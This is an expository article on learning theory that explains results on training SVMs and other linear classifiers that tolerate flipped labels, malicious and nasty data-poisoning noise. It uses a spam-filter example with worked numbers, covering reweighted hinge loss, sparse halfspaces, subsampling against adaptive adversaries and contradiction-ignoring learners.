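The proof uses the gradient of the hinge loss at its minimum. An example with a score y w·x below 1 pulls w in the direction yx, and an example with a score above 1 doesn't pull. If the minimizing w is shorter than the maximum length 1/γ, the pulls must cancel. If its length is 1/γ, they may add up to a vector in the direction of w, because the limit stops w from growing further.

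Suppose the SVM misclassifies a clean email z whose pancake in the direction of w is dense. The signed distance of z is at most zero, so every email in its pancake has a signed distance of at most γ/2. Since the length of w is at most 1/γ, these emails have scores of at most ½, so they all pull on w.

Let u be the unit vector perpendicular to the true hyperplane. Because of the margin, each clean email in the pancake pulls w towards u by at least γ. There are at least (1 − η)ρn of them, so their total pull along u is at least (1 − η)ργn. The other clean emails either pull towards u or don't pull. The corrupted emails that pull form a subset of O, so the hereditary sum norm bounds their total pull in the opposite direction. By assumption, this bound is less than half the pull from the pancake. The total along u is therefore positive, which is impossible if the pulls cancel.

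The remaining case is a w of maximum length. If w is at a right angle to u or points away from it, a leftover pull along w can't have a positive component along u, so the same contradiction arises. Otherwise, the pulls must cancel along the part of u that is perpendicular to w, since the leftover pull has no component there. An email in the pancake lies at least γ along u and at most γ/2 along w, which puts it at least √(γ² − γ²/4), or 0.87γ, along the perpendicular direction. Any clean email that lies the wrong way along this direction must have a score above 1, so it doesn't pull. The corrupted emails can offset at most 0.5γ of each 0.87γ, so the pulls can't cancel.

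The SVM can therefore misclassify only emails without a dense pancake, which make up at most a fraction β of clean mail. Unlike the usual analysis of the hinge loss, the argument doesn't require the total loss to be small. Talwar also extends the proof to other losses that are flat above a score of 1 and have a bounded slope below it, including some that aren't convex.

### Flipped labels pull far less than invented emails

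Suppose the data has d = 10,000 dimensions and the adversary controls 500 examples. If the adversary can invent emails, it can put all 500 at the same point on the unit sphere, which makes their hereditary sum norm 500.

An adversary that can only flip labels has to use genuine emails. Suppose these have length 1 and are spread evenly around the origin. A typical email then has a component of only about 1/√d = 0.01 in any given direction, so 500 of them contribute about 5 in a direction fixed in advance. Their sum points in a direction that depends on the emails themselves, and it is longer, about √500 ≈ 22, because the emails are nearly perpendicular to each other. Once the number of corrupted emails, |O|, exceeds d, the first term, |O|/√d, is larger than the second, √|O|.

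The adversary may also search the sample for emails that happen to line up. Talwar covers this with a theorem on random matrices by Radosław Adamczak and three co-authors. For m flipped labels among n emails from log-concave clusters whose centres lie within μ of the origin, the hereditary sum norm is at most a constant times

√m + mμ + m ln(2n/m)/√d.

To illustrate the condition, suppose that in a set of a million emails, spam forms a Gaussian cluster centred 0.15 from the true hyperplane, genuine mail forms its mirror image on the other side, and the standard deviation is 0.01 in every direction. Practically every email is at least 0.1 from the hyperplane, so γ = 0.1. In any direction, 99.7% of emails lie within three standard deviations of their cluster's centre, and a pancake with τ = 0.03 around such an email holds at least half of clean mail. For a finite sample, Talwar's proof widens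 the pancake slightly, here to 0.05, and halves the density, which leaves at least 250,000 emails in each of these pancakes.

Now an adversary flips 2% of the labels.

| Quantity | 20,000 flipped labels | 20,000 invented emails |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled emails in a dense pancake, at least | 230,000 | 245,000 |
| Their total pull, at least | 23,000 | 24,500 |
| Hereditary sum norm, at most | 4,100 | 20,000 |
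| Twice that norm | 8,200 | 40,000 |
| Does the theorem apply? | Yes | No |

The second column sets the unspecified constant to 1 and allows the adversary to flip 20,000 labels inside a single pancake. The SVM's clean error is then at most about 0.3%, although 2% of the labels are false. With invented emails, the condition holds only up to a noise rate of about 1.2%. An SVM may still perform well at higher noise rates, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

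The same calculation shows why a margin of C/√d is enough. The clean emails in a pancake pull by about ρCn/√d. If the cluster centres lie within a constant multiple of γ of the origin, the flipped labels pull by an amount proportional to ηn/√d, apart from a factor of order ln(2/η). The √d cancels, so the tolerable η depends on C, ρ and the position of the centres, but not on the dimension. However, C must grow like log(1/ε) for log-concave clusters, because the pancakes must be thinner than the margin for all but a fraction ε of emails.

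### Why the earlier limits don't apply

The limit of ε/(1 + ε) on malicious noise applies to learners that must succeed on every clean distribution, including one where a single invoice makes up a fraction ε of the mail. Talwar's theorem does not require this. The invoice's pancake may contain only other copies of the invoice, so its density is only ε, and the forged copies violate the theorem's inequality long before they equal the genuine ones in number.

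The εγ limit for convex losses assumes that the learner must succeed on every distribution with a margin. In Long and Servedio's two-point example, the rare spam makes up 2ε of clean mail and has no other mail near it, so ρ = 2ε. Talwar's inequality then allows malicious noise up to about εγ, or 1.0% for ε = γ = 0.1, and the SVM in that example fails at 3.9%. With a constant ρ, the same inequality allows a malicious rate of order γ, because the factor ε came from the rare spam's small share of clean mail.

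Their four-point example for random noise also fails the inequality. At 10% noise and γ = 0.05, the penalisers pull by at most 0.0225 per training example, while mislabelled copies of the large-margin example alone pull by 0.025. In two dimensions, genuine points can line up perfectly.

A margin and log-concave clusters don't guarantee robustness if there are many clusters. Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, constructs data with both properties for which the general lower bound on the error of randomised rules under malicious noise, η/(2(1 − η)), still holds. At η = 2%, this bound is 1.0%, and the construction needs at least (1 − η)/η = 49 clusters of equal size. A log-concave cluster has no gaps, so a hyperplane with an empty band around it can't cut through one. Two targets that both have a margin can therefore disagree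 only about whole clusters, and the adversary can disguise a cluster only if its share of clean mail is at most η/(1 − η). If the data consist of two or three large clusters, 2% noise is far too little to disguise one.

### Reweighting the hinge loss against invented emails

Talwar's malicious rate is limited to order γ because forgeries can all sit at one point. Shen removes this limit by giving suspicious examples less weight before training. The algorithm has three steps:

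1. It discards examples that are far longer than clean ones should be.
2. It finds a weight between 0 and 1 for each remaining example, so that the weights add up to nearly the number of examples and the weighted average of (v·x)² is at most s² in every direction v.
3. It minimises the weighted hinge loss over all w of length at most 1/γ.

The second step is the outlier removal that Awasthi and colleagues repeat in each band, but Shen applies it only once, to the whole sample. The limit s² comes from the assumptions about clean data.

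Forgeries that make up a fraction η of the data can then pull by at most s√η n in total, by the same argument as for the outlier removal of Klivans and colleagues. In Shen's setting the cluster centres may lie up to 2γ from the origin, so s is about 2.8γ and the forgeries pull by at most about 2.8γ√η n. The clean emails in a pancake pull by about ργn. Both amounts are proportional to γ, so the tolerable rate of forgeries no longer depends on the margin or on the target error.

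This was the first efficient algorithm to tolerate a constant rate of malicious noise, but the constant is very small. The theorem assumes at most 64 log-concave clusters of equal weight, each with variance at most 1/d in every direction, and a margin of at least 16 ln(2/ε)/√d. Under these assumptions, the algorithm tolerates a noise rate of 2⁻³², or about one example in 4.3 billion. At that rate, a training set of a million emails would almost certainly contain no forged emails.

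The guaranteed rate is this small partly because Shen made little effort to optimise the constants. The inequality in the proof already allows 2⁻²⁸ for 64 clusters, and 2⁻¹⁸, or about four in a million, for two. The method also limits the rate. The forgeries' pull shrinks only like √η, so the tolerable rate is proportional to ρ², and ρ falls as the number of clusters grows. Shen acknowledges that the approach can't get close to a rate of one half, the most that any learner could tolerate.

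The other requirements are also demanding. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the margin must be at least 0.48, which is 48 times the largest standard deviation allowed within a cluster. The theorem also requires 2¹⁷ d ln⁴(8d/(εδ)) examples, or about 140 trillion for δ = 0.01. The only informative part of this formula is that the sample size grows in proportion to d, up to logarithmic factors.

### When only a few features matter

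A spam filter may record 10,000 words of which only ten affect the true label. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2025) adapts the reweighted hinge loss to such targets. If the true weight vector has length 1 and at most s nonzero coordinates, the absolute values of its coordinates add up to at most √s. The algorithm imposes this bound as a second constraint on w, which rules out most vectors with weight spread over thousands of words.

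The outlier test then needs to check only directions that meet the same constraint. Finding the direction with the largest variance is NP-hard, so Zeng and Shen replace the search with a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices that can be solved efficiently. The proof also changes, because either constraint or both may now keep the gradient of the loss from being zero at the minimum.

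The number of examples grows as s² log⁵ d. Ignoring constants and the dependence on ε and δ, this is 6.6 million for s = 10 and d = 10,000, compared with 160 million for the general algorithm. The tolerable noise rate is 2⁻²⁸, again with up to 64 clusters. Zeng and Shen say that more careful proofs could raise it to 2⁻⁹/k² for k clusters, or 0.05% for two clusters.

They also prove that, even without noise, any learner needs at least on the order of s(log(1/ε) + log(d/s)) examples under the same assumptions. With s = 10, d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this is only about 90. They cite evidence from statistical query learning that efficient algorithms may need on the order of s² examples.

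### Follow-ups in 2026

Two preprints from 2026 address the weak points of the method. *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* replaces soft weights with clustering. Its algorithm groups the emails, discards every email whose label differs from the majority in its group, and then minimises a multiclass hinge loss. An email with a flipped label in a large cluster is therefore removed before training starts.

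This method works for k classes and tolerates nasty noise at rates up to 1/(2¹²k²), or 0.006% for two classes. The clusters no longer have to be log-concave, as long as their variance is at most σ² in every direction. Such clusters can have much heavier tails, so the required margin grows like σ√(k/ε) instead of σ log(k/ε). For two classes and a target error of 0.1%, the paper's formulas require about five times as large a margin as for log-concave clusters.

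Li asks whether the small noise rate and the logarithm in the margin are artefacts of the proofs, and concludes that they result from testing only the average of (v·x)². Suppose clean mail includes two small clusters on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance σ/√η from it. An adversary can place its forgeries in these clusters without exceeding the variance limit. No weighting based on positions alone can separate the forgeries from the genuine emails, so on average at least a third of the forgeries' pull remains. The total pull is again of order √η.

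Li's own algorithm limits the average of a higher even power, (v·x)^(2t), which penalises distant forgeries more heavily. This reduces the pull of the forgeries from order √η to order tη^(1 − 1/(2t)). At η = 0.01%, the factor η^(1 − 1/(2t)) drops from 1% for t = 1 to 0.1% for t = 2. But the running time rises to n^O(t), and the tolerable rate can never exceed ρ/4.

Li proves that, within this family of methods, a learner can avoid the factor log(1/ε) in the margin only by raising t to order log(1/ε). Shen had suggested avoiding the factor by running the algorithm with a moderate target error inside the shrinking bands of localisation. Li's result doesn't cover such repeated procedures, so Shen's approach remains possible but unproven.

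The table omits constants from the margin, and constants and logarithmic factors from the number of examples. Here σ is the largest standard deviation within a cluster.

| Result | Noise | Clusters | Margin | Noise rate in the theorem | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talwar | Flipped labels | Log-concave | log(1/ε)/√d | An unspecified constant | d |
| Talwar | Malicious | Log-concave | log(1/ε)/√d | Order γ | d |
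| Shen | Malicious | Log-concave | log(1/ε)/√d | 2⁻³² | d |
| Zeng and Shen | Malicious | Log-concave, s relevant features | log(1/ε)/√d | 2⁻²⁸ | s² |
| *Multiclass Linear Classifiers* | Nasty | Bounded variance | σ√(k/ε) | 1/(2¹²k²) | k²d |

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The margin has to be large compared with the spread inside each cluster, so the hyperplane must run through empty space between clusters. In real data, that space is rarely completely empty, but Talwar points out that one can count clean emails inside the margin as corrupted. If they make up 1% of clean mail, the noise rate in the condition and the bound on the clean error each rise by one percentage point.

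Small groups are a more serious problem. In the running example, 40 of 1,000 emails belong to one invoice scam. If their wording sets them apart from all other mail, their pancakes hold only 4% of the data in some directions. An adversary who flips 4% of the labels can mislabel all 40. The theorem can still apply to the other 960 emails if it counts the scam as part of β, but then the filter may let the whole scam through. A cluster is safe under a constant noise rate only if it is much larger than the share of labels the adversary can flip.

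A user can test part of the condition. The proof uses the pancakes only in the direction of the w that the SVM finds, so, as Talwar notes, a clean validation set can show whether they are dense. The user projects the validation emails onto w and counts each one's neighbours. This is far easier than checking every direction in 10,000 dimensions, but it requires some emails with reliable labels.

The inequality in Talwar's paper also holds in a kernel's feature space, but the proof that a sample has dense pancakes when its distribution does needs a number of examples proportional to the dimension, which may be infinite there. One remedy is to project the data at random onto about 1/γ² dimensions and train in that space. Talwar left open whether an ordinary kernel SVM has the same guarantee without the projection. A nonlinear kernel can also turn a log-concave cluster into one that isn't log-concave,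 so the density of the pancakes would need a separate proof.

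## Is it worse if the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt?

SmoothBoost and several other methods have guarantees against malicious noise, where the adversary controls randomly chosen examples. A nasty adversary chooses the examples itself, so it can delete every invoice scam from the training data. With unlimited computing time, the lowest error that deterministic rules can guarantee then rises from η/(1 − η) to 2η, which is at most about double. Blanc and colleagues found that the effect on efficient learners depends on whether the learner has to work for every distribution or only for one.

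### Learners that work for every distribution

Suppose an efficient algorithm learns a class under every distribution, with clean error ε at malicious noise rate η. Blanc and colleagues prove that some efficient algorithm then learns the same class at the same rate of nasty noise, with a clean error of at most

1.01(ε(1 − η) + η).

The factor 1.01 could be any constant above 1. At η = 5%, the best ε that a deterministic rule can guarantee is 5.26%. The expression in brackets is then 0.95 × 5.26% + 5% = 10%. This makes the bound 10.1%, almost exactly the 2η floor for nasty noise.

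The proof treats deletion as a change of distribution. A weaker adversary never sees the sample and can only alter the distribution of labelled emails, moving at most 5% of the probability. It can remove the scams, which make up 4% of mail, plus another 1% of mail, and replace them all with forgeries. The learner then receives the same data as if the removed emails had never existed and a malicious adversary had added the forgeries.

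Because the learner works for every distribution, it also works for mail without scams. It misclassifies at most a fraction ε of that mail, which makes up 95% of the total, and at worst all of the 5% that the adversary removed. Its total error is therefore at most ε(1 − η) + η, where η = 0.05.

The argument still works if the learner assumes a margin, since deleting emails can't move the remaining ones closer to the boundary. It fails if the learner assumes the data follow a distribution of a particular shape, because a Gaussian with a slice cut out is no longer Gaussian.

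### Why seeing the sample hardly helps

A nasty adversary sees the sample before choosing its corruptions. Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that this gives it little extra power. The learner can defend itself by collecting many more emails than it needs and training on a random subsample. The adversary sees the full collection but can't predict which emails the learner will use, so it can't exploit coincidences among them.

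The result covers adversaries who add, delete or replace examples, and those who only change labels. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) had shown that if any conversion of this kind works, subsampling works. Blanc and Valiant report that this earlier work proved the equivalence in only two cases, for adversaries who add examples and for statistical query algorithms.

If the original learner needs n examples, the larger sample has on the order of

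n⁴(ln K)²/t⁴

examples. Here K is the number of ways the adversary can change one example, and t is the increase in failure probability that we allow. For n = 1,000, emails with 100 yes-or-no features and t = 0.1, this is about 5 × 10¹⁹ emails, ignoring constants. The equivalence is therefore a statement about polynomial growth, and its bound is useless for choosing a sample size. Blanc and Valiant nevertheless recommend that practitioners try subsampling when they are unsure which adversary they face.

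Learning can require more examples when the adversary sees the sample before corrupting it. Suppose a source produces a fixed set of emails, all equally often, and we want to estimate how many there are. If there are a million, a sample of 10,000 contains about 50 repeated pairs, and we can estimate the size of the set from the number of repeats. An adversary who sees the sample can remove nearly all the repeats by deleting about 50 emails. An adversary who has to commit in advance doesn't know which emails will repeat. Blanc and Valiant prove that, for a set of M emails, about √M examples are enough if the adversary commits in advance, but about M, up to logarithmic factors, are needed if the adversary sees the sample first.

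A later result for infinite domains gives a class of distributions that a learner can identify from finitely many examples if the adversary adds data without seeing the sample, but not if the adversary sees the sample first. The result doesn't affect an algorithm that reads a limited number of bits per example, because its domain is effectively finite.

A nasty adversary can also corrupt more examples in some samples than in others, as long as the number of corruptions follows a binomial distribution. In a sample of size m, that number typically exceeds its average by no more than about √m. A random subsample of n emails contains any of these extra corruptions with probability at most about n/√m, which is negligible when m is much larger than n².

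Blanc and colleagues use the equivalence to extend smooth boosting to nasty noise. The noise rate the booster can tolerate is still proportional to the target error, and the weak learner only has to tolerate malicious noise. The same reasoning extends Kearns and Li's conversion, which reruns a noise-free learner, to nasty noise at rates of order (log m)/m.

### A secret key that malicious noise can only erase

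If a learner's guarantee covers only one distribution, it no longer applies once the adversary removes the scams. Blanc and colleagues prove that the gap between the rates of malicious and nasty noise that efficient algorithms can tolerate can then be arbitrarily large, assuming that one-way functions exist. For any ratio r, they construct a class that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy on uniform data with malicious noise at some rate η. With nasty noise at rate η/r, no efficient algorithm can learn the same class to even 51% accuracy.

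The construction divides all possible emails into two parts. On the "value side", a pseudorandom function determines the labels, so an efficient learner can't predict them without the function's secret key. On the "key side", the labels form a long code word that leads to the key. This side is divided into blocks, one for each bit of the code word, and every email in a block has that bit as its label.

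Suppose the clean data contain about 100 emails from each block. A learner that knows the distribution knows to expect this number, so it can ignore a label that appears only 30 times in a block. To hide a bit, a malicious adversary has to add about 100 emails with the opposite label. The learner can then detect that the bit is missing and doesn't mistake it for the opposite bit. A nasty adversary can replace all 100 emails with falsely labelled copies, which makes the block look like a genuine one with the opposite bit.

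The word comes from an error-correcting code, whose redundancy lets a reader recover a damaged word. Nearly every bit of every word in this code is +1. The nasty adversary flips the few −1 bits, so every word becomes the same string of +1s and contains no information about the key.

Suppose the key side holds 2% of all emails and at most 1% of the bits in a word are −1. The nasty adversary then has to corrupt only 0.02% of the data. With a suitable code, the learner can narrow the word down to a short list of candidates as long as fewer than about 8% of its bits are missing. It then tests each candidate on the data and keeps the one that contradicts the fewest labels. To erase 8% of the bits, a malicious adversary would have to control about 0.16% of the data, eight times as much as the nasty adversary needs.

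Words made up almost entirely of +1s are too predictable to serve as keys, so Blanc and colleagues use a function called a seeded extractor to combine the word with a short extra string and produce a key that is almost uniformly random. The extra string is short enough that the learner can try every possibility.

In this construction, the ratio between the two noise rates is about log₂(1/ω) + 1.4, where ω is the fraction of bits that are −1, so it grows slowly as ω shrinks. A ratio of 100 requires words in which only about one bit in 10³⁰ is −1, and no computer could store words that long. The ratio therefore has no upper limit in theory, but this construction can't make it very large on data of realistic size.

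This class is consistent with the equivalence for learners that must work under every distribution, because no efficient learner can learn the class under every distribution, even with malicious noise. Suppose the clean data contain no emails from the blocks whose bit is −1, and the adversary adds emails from those blocks with the label +1. The learner then sees the same string of +1s as under nasty noise.

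### Learners that ignore contradictions

The learner in that construction uses contradictory examples, which are two copies of the same email with opposite labels, to detect where the adversary has interfered. Blanc and colleagues ask what happens if a learner doesn't use this information. They define an ICE ("ignore contradictory examples") algorithm as one whose output stays the same when we add an email to the data twice, once with each label.

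Their example is the family of correlational statistical query algorithms, which use the data only to estimate averages of g(x)·y for chosen functions g. A contradictory pair adds g(x) − g(x) = 0 to such an average. Servedio's averaging rule also qualifies, because the two copies cancel in the sum of the vectors yx.

Under the definition, a contradictory pair has no effect on an algorithm that minimises a total loss if the pair adds the same loss whatever score the rule gives the email. The table shows the loss from one pair at two scores.

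| Quantity minimised | Loss from the pair at score 0.5 | At score 2 | Ignores contradictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of mistakes | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Unhinged loss | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Hinge loss | 2 | 3 | No |
| Logistic loss | 1.4 | 2.3 | No |
| Exponential loss (AdaBoost) | 2.3 | 7.5 | No |

The ordinary SVM and AdaBoost fail the test, because a contradictory pair pulls the email's score towards zero. Outlier removal fails too, since both copies count towards the variance of the points. We can turn any algorithm into an ICE algorithm by deleting contradictory pairs before training, but we then need a new proof that the modified algorithm tolerates malicious noise.

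For ICE algorithms, Blanc and colleagues prove that tolerating malicious noise at rate η implies tolerating nasty noise at rate cη, for any fixed c < 1/2, with almost the same error. This holds even if the learner works for only one distribution.

The proof shows how a malicious adversary can delete emails. Suppose it controls 50 of 1,000 positions, which leaves 950 clean emails. It uses 25 positions to add copies of 25 scam emails with the label "genuine". The learner ignores both the originals and the copies, which removes 25 clean emails. The adversary fills the other 25 positions with any forgeries it likes. The learner is left with 925 clean emails and 25 forgeries, exactly as if a nasty adversary had replaced 25 of 950 emails. The malicious adversary needs two forgeries for each replacement instead of one.

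The malicious adversary must see the whole sample to do this, but Blanc and Valiant's subsampling argument shows that seeing it makes little difference. The nasty noise rate has to stay slightly below η/2 because the number of corruptions varies by chance.

Blanc and colleagues also show that the factor of two is the best possible if one-way functions exist. They again hide a key in the labels, but now the key side is slightly larger than the malicious adversary's share of the data. With η = 5%, the key side could hold 55 of 1,000 emails. A nasty adversary can cancel the whole key side with about 28 corruptions, just over half of 50, by making about half of these emails contradict the other half. A malicious adversary has 50 forgeries, but about 52 clean emails from the key side survive, so it can't cancel them all.

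The ICE learner must recover the key from this small surplus of correct labels. It picks each bit at random, with probabilities that depend on the size of the surplus. A majority vote in each block would be too easy to defeat, because 11 forgeries would always outvote 10 clean emails. With random choice, the same 11 forgeries produce the wrong bit only 55% of the time, and the adversary needs 20 to make the wrong bit certain. The learner then recovers the key using a code that can correct errors in nearly half of its bits.

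### Why a held-out test can fail

Without noise, we can easily make a learner more reliable by running it many times on separate data, testing the resulting rules on held-out emails and keeping the best one. If each run fails with probability 10%, the chance that 20 runs all fail is 1 in 10²⁰.

Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the training data and the held-out emails together, so it can pass information about the test to the learner. Blanc and colleagues construct an artificial learner that fails because of this. The correct rule gives every email the same label, and the learner returns that rule in nine runs out of ten. In the remaining runs, it looks for a special email that encodes a list of other emails, then returns a rule that is right on the listed emails and wrong on all other ordinary emails.

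The adversary inserts copies of a special email that lists the entire data set. Every label is correct, including those on the inserted copies, so the bad rules make no mistakes on the held-out emails. They are still wrong on at least 99% of mail, because the data set contains at most 1% of all possible emails. Testing on the held-out emails therefore can't distinguish good rules from bad ones, and the final rule is bad about 10% of the time, however often we run the learner.

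The solution is to skip the test. Blanc and colleagues shuffle the data, divide them into k groups and train one rule on each group. The final classifier picks one of the k rules at random for each new email, so its error is the average of their errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, this average exceeds the expected error of a single run by at most

√(4.5 ln(2/δ)/k).

For an excess of 5 percentage points and δ = 1%, this requires about 9,500 runs. In the example above, the resulting classifier would have an error of about 10%, and almost certainly no more than 15%, instead of a one-in-ten chance of an error near 100%.

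The adversary can coordinate its forgeries across groups, so the rules aren't independent, but the proof shows that coordination doesn't help much. Suppose it made the average error too high in 1% of cases. If we pick a random group from one of those cases, its clean emails are distributed almost like an ordinary sample. Blanc and colleagues show that the two distributions differ by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2k)), or 1.6% here, and the same bound applies to the number of corruptions in the group. An adversary facing a single run could therefore imitate such a group every time and push the learner's expected error above its guaranteed value, which would contradict the guarantee.

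This method also completes the proof of the equivalence. Subsampling alone requires a sample that grows like 1/δ⁴, so reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% would take 100 million times as many emails. With repeated runs, the same reduction takes only about twice as many.

### Open questions

The final classifier's predictions are partly random. A majority vote among the k rules would be deterministic, but its error could be twice their average error. Blanc and colleagues give a deterministic version of the equivalence, but its sample size grows polynomially with 1/δ. They leave open whether a deterministic rule can avoid this growth, and whether randomised rules can improve on the error bound.

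Guy Blanc's later work on optimal error partly answers the second question. The best error for randomised rules under malicious noise is ½ · η/(1 − η), or 2.63% at η = 5%. Substituting this for ε in ε(1 − η) + η gives 3η/2, or 7.5%. This is the best error that randomised rules can guarantee under nasty noise when the distribution is unknown, so no general conversion can improve on the formula at that value of ε. A conversion that starts from a deterministic learner might still gain from randomness.

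For learners that know the distribution, the main question is whether large gaps occur outside artificial classes. There is no large gap for halfspaces on Gaussian data, where efficient algorithms reach an error of order η under nasty noise. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Blanc and colleagues still leave open whether ignoring contradictions is the best strategy for every natural class, and whether some property of a class guarantees a small gap.
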